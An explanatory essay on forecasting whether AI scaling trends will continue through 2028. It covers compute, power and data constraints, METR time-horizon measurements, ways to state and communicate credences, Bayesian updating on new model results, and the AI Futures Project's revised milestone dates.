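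AI developers can increase their compute faster than chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year, and from 25% it would reach 100% in about three years. If their use grew threefold a year, it would take seven or eight years. This estimate is rough because spending isn't the same as compute, but it suggests that chip supply will constrain developers more after 2028 than before.

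**Electricity and construction.** Epoch AI estimates that one site Amazon built for Anthropic has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Under the 2025 projection, a single training run would need gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI has said it isn't certain that so much growth in power is feasible by 2030. Construction has kept up so far, with the record for computing capacity at one site doubling every seven months since August 2024.

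Larger sites take longer to build, though. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years, and that Meta's planned Hyperion site will take four to five. With lead times this long, many of the sites that will train 2028's models must already be under construction, which is reassuring about 2028 but less so about 2030.

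**Training time.** Developers have also gained compute by running their chips for longer. Training runs have grown about 40% longer each year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer and growth in chips didn't speed up to compensate, compute growth would slow to between three- and fourfold a year.

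Under the square-root rule, training with 1,000 times the compute requires about 32 times as much text. In its 2025 projection, Epoch considered that developers could overcome this challenge with images, video and synthetic data (text produced by AI models). No one has shown that this works at that scale, and reinforcement learning also needs practice tasks.

**Algorithmic ideas** are the hardest to forecast, partly because companies keep their methods secret. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that, but the pace suggests that researchers have found many new ideas. A forecaster can't infer from this how many are left to find.

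### Four conditions at 90%

A forecaster might think the trend needs money, chips, electricity and data, and give each a 90% chance of holding up. If the four conditions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁴, or 66%. They aren't independent, because a financial crash would hit money, chip orders and power stations together. If there is a 6% chance of a shock that breaks all four, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all of them hold rises to about 79%, even though each still has a 90% chance. If they always held or failed together, it would be 90%.

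The product also assumes that the trend needs every input. If text ran short, developers might use more compute to generate practice problems. If that worked 80% of the time, the data condition would fail in 2% of cases instead of 10%, and the product, still assuming independence, would be 0.9³ × 0.98, or 71%.

A forecaster can also lower the product just by listing more conditions. Ten conditions at 90% each give 35%, but splitting "electricity" into turbines, permits and transformers adds no evidence that electricity will run out. To avoid this, the forecaster should estimate the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones have held. For example, a site's owner will try much harder to secure power if the money and chips have arrived on time.

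### What the main camps expect

Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether scaling will keep delivering gains, and whether those gains will be enough to reach human-level AI. Only the first matters for the three 2028 questions.

The case for expecting the trend to continue is that loss has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude, no one has identified a scale at which the power law must fail, and developers have found a way past each obstacle so far. Sarma and colleagues use Amodei as their example of someone who holds this view. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that models would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years.

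The case for diminishing returns comes partly from the same power law. Loss falls so slowly with compute that at some point the next hundredfold increase may cost more than it earns. The usual reply is that small reductions in loss have come with large gains on tests, and that reinforcement learning has added further gains. Neither pattern has to continue, so the possibility of diminishing returns is a good reason to keep the credence well below 1.

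Others think AI needs new ideas. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models trained to predict the next token lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and any real ability to plan. In 2022 he proposed a different design that learns abstract representations by observation. He said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that current models generalise much worse than people do.

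The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning can produce general intelligence at all. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out a year before GPT-4, and capability as measured by Ho and colleagues has since risen at a steady rate. The title was wrong as a forecast of test results. LeCun's and Sutskever's arguments are mostly about whether scaling is enough, so someone could accept both and still give a high credence to two more years of growth in time horizons. Their arguments are more relevant to the broad question of whether high scores will mean that AI can do a job.

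A third group expects acceleration, because AI systems that are good at programming and research can help to build their successors. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that if the faster recent trend persisted, AI could carry out week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027, which might start this feedback loop. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI would be able to carry out 40-hour projects in about two months. The main counterargument is that researchers also need chips for experiments, and the supply of chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is among the most direct evidence on this. Acceleration would make a "yes" on the capability question more likely, because any doubling time below 150 days is enough.

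### Testing the argument from past walls

Amodei's argument that developers have overcome every predicted barrier needs checking for selection effects, because any trend has an unbroken record until it ends. Chip clock speeds, for example, kept rising until the mid-2000s.

A trend's record of getting past walls is still evidence that it is robust. Suppose robust trends get past each wall 95% of the time and fragile ones 70%. A robust trend then has a 77% chance of getting past five walls and a fragile one 17%, a likelihood ratio of 4.6. If one new trend in five is robust, getting past five walls raises the credence that this one is robust from 20% to about 53%.

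Taking the starting figure from famous trends such as Moore's law would count survival twice. These trends are famous because they survived, so perhaps half of them are robust. Multiplying those even odds by 4.6 counts survival again and gives 82%. In this example, the error raises the chance of getting past the next wall from about 83% to 90%. Someone who has already raised their credence because the trend is six years old makes a similar mistake if they then count the walls it got past as separate evidence.

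The list of walls also depends on who compiles it. Someone looking back will tend to remember the confident predictions that failed, and may overlook partial slowdowns, such as when growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. They may also count a wall as passed when developers went around it, as they did by turning to reinforcement learning. Counting it as passed is fair if the claim is about capability, but not if it is about pretraining.

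A list of possible bottlenecks written in advance makes a better test. None of the four bottlenecks in Epoch's 2024 study has stopped the growth of compute so far. But Epoch was studying limits in 2030, so continued growth to 2026 is an easier test than continued growth to 2030.

### Combining the evidence into one number

The capability question is a useful example, though the numbers here are illustrative judgements. At 110 days per doubling, horizons would double 6.6 times in two years, and a "yes" requires about 4.9 doublings. For a trend this fast, the spread of forecast errors across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied suggests a roughly 0.70 to 0.81 chance of a "yes", so 0.75 is a reasonable base rate. An estimate based on how long the fast trend has already lasted gives 0.60.

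To make the causal estimate, the forecaster might assign a probability of 0.8 to money, chips and electricity growing at close to the recent pace, because much of the construction for 2028 is already under way. If these inputs do grow that fast, the capability trend might have a 0.8 chance of lasting. If they don't, the chance might be 0.4, because better methods could make up for some of the shortfall. The overall probability that the trend lasts is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

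This estimate leaves out causes that nobody listed. No such cause has stopped AI scaling in six years, so the age formula gives a 25% chance that one will in the next two years. Since the formula tends to exaggerate the risk of unprecedented events, 10% may be more sensible. If the capability trend would have a 0.3 chance of surviving such a surprise, the causal estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.68. The estimates based on age and past errors don't require this adjustment, because surprises caused some of the breaks and errors in the historical record.

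Expert opinion is harder to use because the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review are about when human-level AI will arrive, not whether horizons will keep doubling. A forecaster could instead assign a probability to each camp's view, such as 0.5 to steady continuation, 0.3 to diminishing returns and 0.2 to acceleration. If the chances of a "yes" under those views are 0.85, 0.4 and 0.95, the starting credence is their weighted average, about 0.74.

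| Basis | Credence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the fast trend | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Errors of past technology forecasts | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Causal model with a reserve | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Weighted camps | 0.74 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is about 0.70. Averaging the four estimates is safer than treating them as separate pieces of evidence and multiplying their odds, because they all draw on the same few years of growth. The age-based estimate gets the least weight because it uses no information about AI.

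Any choice of weights gives a result between 0.60 and 0.75, so the judgements behind each row deserve more attention than the weights. For example, a forecaster who gave the capability trend a 0.6 instead of a 0.8 chance of lasting when the inputs hold up would end with about 0.65.

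## Stating the credence

A forecaster with a credence of about 0.70 on the capability question for 2028 can report it to others in words or as a single probability, an interval or a full distribution, but each form leaves something out.

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Horizons will probably keep doubling quickly" | Which probability the speaker means |
| Single probability | 0.70 that the doubling time is 150 days or less | How far from 150 days the result might be, and how firm the evidence is |
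| Interval | 80% that the doubling time is between 85 and 290 days | Which values inside the range are more likely |
| Full distribution | A probability for every possible doubling time | The assumptions behind the curve |

### Words

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that he and his colleagues in US intelligence warned in March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

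Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He thought they meant that the odds were good.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin. He wanted to keep "possible" for events where there was too little evidence to give odds. Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected that many readers would miss such fine distinctions. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement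 about other terms.

Later research suggests that the poets were partly right. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) include a scale on which "very likely" means more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 responses. Participants read sentences from the reports and estimated the probabilities. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's scientists intended. The average for "very likely" was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

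Some participants saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that this raised the share who read the terms as intended from 27% to 40%. Most of these participants still gave a figure outside the printed range, though some may have been giving their own opinion about the climate instead of interpreting the sentence.

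What people mean by a probability word also depends on the subject. In studies of health risks, "very likely" averaged 84%, according to the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering one was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of them said 50 or fewer. The answers may have been low because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to someone who knows the consequences. People who forecast AI disasters may use "likely" in the same way.

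Asking a chatbot to interpret the words doesn't solve the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models also differ in the probabilities they assign to such words, most of all to "possible".

The wording of a credence can also imply a recommendation. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of 30 to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. Readers could likewise respond differently to "it's possible that scaling will continue" and "it's uncertain whether scaling will continue".

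### What rounding costs

Numbers avoid these problems, but they may suggest more precision than a forecaster has. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. They graded each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. They then divided the probability scale into a few equal categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category, and measured how much worse the scores became.

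| Number of categories | All forecasters: mean (median) loss | Superforecasters: mean (median) loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two, like "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's participants. Their losses look large partly because their original scores were close to zero. If a forecaster's true credence is p, their expected score for stating it is p(1 − p). Stating q instead adds (p − q)² to that score. With three categories, credences of 0.70 and 0.97 both round to 0.83, which makes the expected score about 8% worse for the first and 64% worse for the second.

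Precision matters most near 0% and 100%. Rounding a credence of 72% to 70% changes little, but rounding 99% to 95% makes the stated chance of being wrong five times as high.

The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the study can't show how much precision is worthwhile over two years. Participants also weren't asked to forecast in words. Even over these short periods, about six probability categories were enough to avoid a statistically detectable loss of accuracy on the average question, though the average superforecaster needed about 11. For a two-year forecast about AI, steps of five percentage points are probably precise enough.

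### Intervals and distributions

A credence of 0.70 that the doubling time will be at most 150 days doesn't show whether the forecaster expects 140 days or 90. Intervals make this clearer, but people are bad at producing them.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals when the answer was a quantity. For one question, readers estimated the percentage of participants in a programming contest that the best AI system would have beaten. They could have answered "0 to 100%", but their intervals were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could contain the correct answer, whatever it turned out to be.

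One surprising result can make a whole group of well-calibrated people wrong at once, because they rely on the same evidence. But Carlini could tell that the respondents were overconfident without knowing the result, because no possible result would have made 90% of them right. He found similar overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected AI to transform the economy soon and among those who expected it to fizzle out.

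Some respondents may have paid little attention to the "90%". Teigen reports that software developers estimating how long their work would take gave equally wide intervals whether they were asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. You can check a 90% interval by asking whether you would bet $9 to win $1 that the answer falls inside it.

Readers misinterpret intervals as well. According to Teigen, they often assume that every value inside the range is equally likely, and they judge a forecast wrong if the result falls just outside it. Giving the median along with the interval helps with the first problem. A full distribution also lets readers work out the probability for any threshold they care about. But a smooth curve can look like a measurement, even though much of its shape may come from the forecaster's choice of model.

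### Four distinctions

The **most likely** year for an event can be much earlier than the **median** year, the first year by which the event has at least a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 41% later or never. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, a 2026 post by the team behind the scenario AI 2027, criticizes several newspapers for comparing the team's old most likely year with its new median. Such a comparison can make a forecast appear to have moved later even if it hasn't changed.

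People often drop the "if" when they repeat a **conditional** credence, which makes it sound **unconditional**, so it's safest to give both numbers.

A forecaster's **own impression** is what they would believe from their own analysis, before allowing for disagreement from other informed people. Their **all-things-considered view** includes that allowance. The all-things-considered view is usually better for deciding what to do, while the own impression is more useful for pooling opinions. If two forecasters have impressions of 0.9 and 0.5 and each moves halfway towards the other, both will report 0.7. A third person would see perfect agreement and might become too confident in 0.7. Phrasing can also shift the number. Teigen cites a study in which people gave higher figures for "I am certain" than for "it is certain" about the same event.

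A **probability inside a model** is conditional on the model being right. Suppose a model gives a trend a 99% chance of continuing, but the forecaster thinks the model has a 90% chance of being right and would give the trend a 50% chance if the model is wrong. Their credence should then be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. Raising the model's 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point. Very high credences therefore depend mostly on how much the forecaster trusts the model.

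### Amodei's 90%

In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that scaling was "a 50/50 thing" when he first saw it in 2019. He now put 90% on a "country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within ten years. By this he meant AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates that can also do digital work through the same interfaces as people. Of the remaining 10%, he put about 5% on outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan or turmoil at several AI companies, and another 5% on tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

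Amodei's two numbers show that he became more confident, but not by how much, because they may be for different claims. The 90% is for a level of ability with a deadline, while he said of 2019 only that there was maybe a 50% chance that "this" would happen. If the claim were the same, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would mean that seven years of evidence had multiplied the odds by nine. If he meant that scaling would eventually lead to such AI, his 2019 credence in getting there by 2036 can't have been much above 0.5 and was probably lower, so the odds have probably risen more than ninefold. If he meant that it would happen within ten years, the deadline was 2029, so his 2019 credence for 2036 would have been at least 0.5 and the odds would have risen ninefold at most.

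The two 5% risks also apply to different claims. Shocks could delay everything, but the doubt about verification doesn't affect programming, because a computer can check much of the work. His credence that AI will be able to do programming from start to finish within ten years is therefore about 95%. For the country of geniuses, his credence if there are no shocks is 0.90/0.95, also about 95%.

Together, the two risks account for the whole 10%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that returns to scaling diminish even on easily checked tasks, or that investors lose patience. He did describe the shocks as examples of how unpredictable the world is, so the first 5% may include some causes he didn't name. Even so, his 90% looks more like a probability that assumes his account of AI progress is right than one that allows for it being wrong. It also seems to be his own impression. He said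 that in "some sane world" it would be outside the mainstream to doubt that this will happen by 2035, which suggests he knew many people did doubt it.

Later in the interview he gave "99%, 95%" for the same ten years. A credence of 99% is inconsistent with a 5% chance that shocks alone cause a ten-year delay. People round freely in conversation, so the inconsistency shouldn't count much against him, but a listener can't tell whether he thinks the chance of failure is one in ten or one in a hundred.

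He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. This is consistent with the 90% if the yearly chance of arrival stays constant, because a 50% chance within three years then implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(10/3), or about 90%, within ten. But someone who heard only "90% within ten years" might plan for the mid-2030s without knowing that Amodei thought arrival by early 2029 was about as likely as not. He gave no test for the milestone beyond saying that everyone in Washington would know if it had arrived.

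### Whether thin evidence justifies a single number

Many people object to giving precise numbers for such claims. Friedman and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities had "no real value" unless they came from plenty of reliable data, and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of some uncertain matters that "we simply do not know". Teigen describes a more moderate view, the congruence principle, which holds that a statement should be only as precise as the uncertainty allows.

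Some philosophers conclude that a belief is sometimes best represented by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and a second coin is bent and has never been tossed. You might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both, even though you have far more evidence about the first. You could express this difference by keeping 0.5 for the first coin and giving the second an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.8. The case for imprecise credences seems strong for AI trends, where reasonable methods gave probabilities from 0.60 to 0.75 for the same question.

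Critics reply that imprecise credences lead to bad decisions. For example, one bet might win $3 if a claim is true and lose $2 if it is false, while a second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $1. The first bet is favourable at any probability above 0.4 and the second at any probability below 0.6, so someone with a single credence will always want at least one of them. Someone whose credence is 0.3 to 0.8, and who accepts only bets that are favourable across the whole range, will refuse both if they are offered one at a time. Defenders can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but it's hard to do this for every choice that might come up later.

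Imprecise credences can also make it hard to learn. Bayes' rule applies to each probability in the set, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move a credence of 0.5–0.85 to about 0.80–0.96. But a set that runs from 0 to 1 will still run from 0 to 1 after any amount of ordinary evidence. The ends of a range also need to be justified, and someone who can't choose between 0.70 and 0.72 as a single credence may find it no easier to choose between 0.50 and 0.52 as a lower limit.

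The results of Friedman and colleagues count against Mill's view, at least for short-range questions. Their volunteers had no large data sets for most questions, yet rounding their numbers still lost information. This doesn't refute imprecise credences as an account of belief, but when communicating a forecast, a forecaster can answer most of the objection by giving a single number and saying how far they would expect it to move with more research. That keeps the forecast easy to score and distinguishes the well-tested coin from the bent one.

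### A model statement

A forecaster could state their view of the time-horizon trend in five lines. The numbers are illustrative, and the first line uses the criteria already set out for the capability question.

1. On 5 December 2026, my credence is 0.70 that METR's newest task suite will show a doubling time of 150 days or less for record-setting public models released in 2027 and 2028.
2. This allows for wars, pauses and funding crises. It would be 0.78 if money, chips and electricity keep growing at close to the recent pace, which I think is 80% likely, and 0.38 if they don't.
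3. My median for the doubling time is 125 days, and my 80% interval is 85 to 290 days.
4. The 0.70 takes account of experts who disagree with me, and of causes that my model leaves out. Without the allowance for those causes, it would be about 0.72.
5. The evidence is thin, and another week of research could easily move my credence to 0.60 or 0.80.

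## Revising the credence on new evidence

A forecaster whose credence of 0.70 rests on thin evidence should expect to revise it. Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a new piece of evidence E, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, or a credence of 75%. The hard part is working out how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. For a measurement, that probability depends on how noisy the measurement is.

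### Two Claude models and two growth rates

Suppose that in late 2025 a forecaster gave 50% credence to METR's time horizons doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, and 50% to their doubling every four months. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months later, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours.

1. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon should grow by 2.5/7 = 0.36 doublings between the two releases. With a four-month doubling time, it should grow by 2.5/4 = 0.63.
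2. The measured growth, x, was 1.17 doublings, more than either hypothesis predicted.
3. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the probability of measuring x when a hypothesis predicts d is proportional to exp(−(x − d)²/2s²).
4. The likelihood ratio in favour of the faster rate is therefore exp([(x − 0.36)² − (x − 0.63)²]/2s²), which is exp(0.36/2s²).

So the result depends on s. METR's 95% intervals run from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are 0.54 and 0.93 doublings. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of √(0.54² + 0.93²), or 1.07 doublings. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.17, which raises the credence in the faster rate from 50% to 54%.

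But the errors aren't independent. METR explains that its intervals represent the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two models attempted the same tasks. An error that inflates both horizons by the same factor leaves the gap in doublings unchanged. If such shared errors cancelled and left only 0.3 doublings of noise, the likelihood ratio would be 7.5 and the credence would rise to 88%.

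METR has since revised its figure for Opus 4.5. On version 1.1 of its task suite, the current horizons are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gap of 1.30 doublings.

| Noise in the gap | Credence with the first figures | Credence with the current figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 doublings (independent errors) | 54% | 55% |
| 0.6 doublings | 62% | 65% |
| 0.3 doublings | 88% | 92% |

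METR produced some direct evidence about the noise when it changed the software that runs its tests and measured five models on the same tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0. The typical change (the root mean square) was 0.36 doublings. Part of that came from two models that did consistently better with the old software. But we can't tell from repeating a test whether the chosen tasks happen to suit one model better than another. A noise level of 0.6 doublings seems more reasonable than 0.3, so the forecaster should end up at about 65%.

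Most people rely on intuition instead of doing this calculation. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A jump from 5 hours to 12 sounds dramatic, so a forecaster could easily treat it as strong evidence when it is fairly weak.

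### How updates go wrong

Bayes' rule only divides credence among the hypotheses on the list, so it can't raise credence in a true hypothesis that the forecaster left out. If the noise really were 0.3 doublings, the measured gap would be more than two standard deviations above what even the four-month rate predicts, which suggests that a hypothesis is missing. If the forecaster had given 10% to a two-month doubling time and 45% to each of the other two rates, credence in the two-month rate would have risen to 71%. But Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026, so the missing hypothesis was probably larger noise or uneven jumps between releases.

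A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) recalls that in 2018 OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. A few people calculated that training runs would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that either human-level AI would arrive before then or progress would stall. They did not consider that the measured trend might be wrong. According to the commenter, compute was actually doubling every six to ten months.

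Counting correlated results as if they were independent overstates the evidence. If three new models each give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of faster growth, and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 8 and a credence of 50% should rise to 89%. If all three look good only because the test suite's tasks favour new models, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the credence should rise only to 67%. For models tested on one suite, the combined ratio will usually fall between 2 and 8.

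A warning that hasn't come true doesn't always need to be explained away. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending new weapons to Ukraine. One is that each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and the other is that there is no chance. If both theories start at 50% and three weapons provoke no strike, the first should fall only to 48.5%.

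Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories. The first says that the scaling trend is certain to continue, and the second says that each new generation of AI models has some chance of ending it. If that chance is 2%, three successful generations should barely change their credence in the second theory. If it is 50%, their credence should fall from 50% to 11%. They might try to avoid this update by saying that the three generations didn't really count as scaling, but they should ask whether they would have accepted that excuse from the other side if the trend had broken.

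*METR Time Horizons* described the faster growth estimates from version 1.1 of METR's task suite as the most relevant news for people who follow AI. The estimates rose mostly because of the new tasks, so they were a reason to revise beliefs about past growth, not a sign that growth had just sped up.

The revision of Opus 4.5's figure from 320 minutes to 293 can cause a similar mistake. With 0.6 doublings of noise, the first figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.66 and the current ones give 1.82. The forecaster should go back to even odds and apply only the 1.82, which gives a credence of 65%. Multiplying by both ratios would count the same two models twice and give 75%.

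Converting one measure into another adds a further risk. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted a jump in a composite capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon within two months, which implied a horizon of 87 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That figure was inferred from the index rather than measured. In November, public models reached at most 27 hours on METR's newer suite. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the conversion.

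### Why you can't expect to change your mind

Bayes' rule implies that credences form a martingale, meaning that today's credence must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Suppose a forecaster at 0.70 thinks there is a 60% chance of a good result that would move them to 0.80, and a 40% chance of a bad one that would move them to 0.55. The average is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70, which matches their current credence. If the bad result would move them only to 0.65, the average would be 0.74, and they should already be at 0.74.

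Carlsmith applied this to worries about AI. He noticed that when a model such as GPT-4 came out, many people tried it, were impressed, and became much more worried that AI would cause a catastrophe. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But anyone who already expects the next few models to be impressive should worry now. Carlsmith had made this mistake himself, partly, he thinks, because his gut feelings don't respond to a danger until it becomes concrete.

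The rule also limits how far a credence is likely to move. No one should put more than a 50% chance on their credence in a claim later doubling, or more than a 10% chance on it growing tenfold. If there were a 60% chance of doubling, the expected future credence would be at least 1.2 times today's. The forecaster at 0.70 has a credence of 0.30 in "no", so the chance that it will ever reach 0.60 is at most 50%.

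The direction of a revision can still be predictable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone has a 42% credence in catastrophe and an 80% chance of becoming more worried when GPT-6 arrives. These numbers are consistent if, for instance, their credence would be 50% with a frighteningly capable GPT-6 and 10% with a disappointing one. Their credence will probably rise by 8 points but might fall by 32, and the expected change is zero. A forecaster who expects a trend to hold is often in this position, since each uneventful year raises their credence a little and a break in the trend would lower it a lot.

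Carlsmith adds that the rule is no reason to stick to an old number. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake and say 10%.

### A test for too much movement

An outsider can sometimes tell that a forecaster is updating badly without knowing anything about the subject. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct starting point, the expected movement in credence equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence π over time, and uncertainty at a given time is π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

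Suppose two fair coins are tossed one after the other. Before the first toss, the credence in two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

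Movement is the squared change in a credence, (π′ − π)², and uncertainty is π(1 − π). In a single step from π to π′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). Under the martingale rule, the expected value of π′ is π, so this difference averages to zero. A positive average means that the forecaster tends to drift back towards 50%, as people do when they overreact to news or neglect what they knew before. A negative average suggests that the forecaster clings to old views or underreacts to news.

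Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose credences moved a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, so the excess was partly a personal habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

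The test needs a lot of data. For one series that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the simplest proof shows only that movement should exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. A more complicated proof lowers that threshold from 5 to about 2.07, and Augenblick and Rabin think the true threshold is near 1.31. A swing from 20% to 80% adds 0.36 to the movement, so even with a threshold of 1.31, it would take four such swings to raise serious suspicion. Too little movement can't be detected in a single series, because a rational forecaster might have received a long run of small, reassuring signals.

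### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates in public several times. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group then moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. The forecasts are for different milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
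- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2032 for Eli Lifland |
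| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 for the whole team, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The table leaves out 2027 because it was the date in a scenario, not a median. Comparing the April row with the November ones would also be misleading, since the Automated Coder is the easier milestone. The clearest change in a forecast for the same milestone is Kokotajlo's for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which moved from even odds before 2029 to a likely arrival in 2027.

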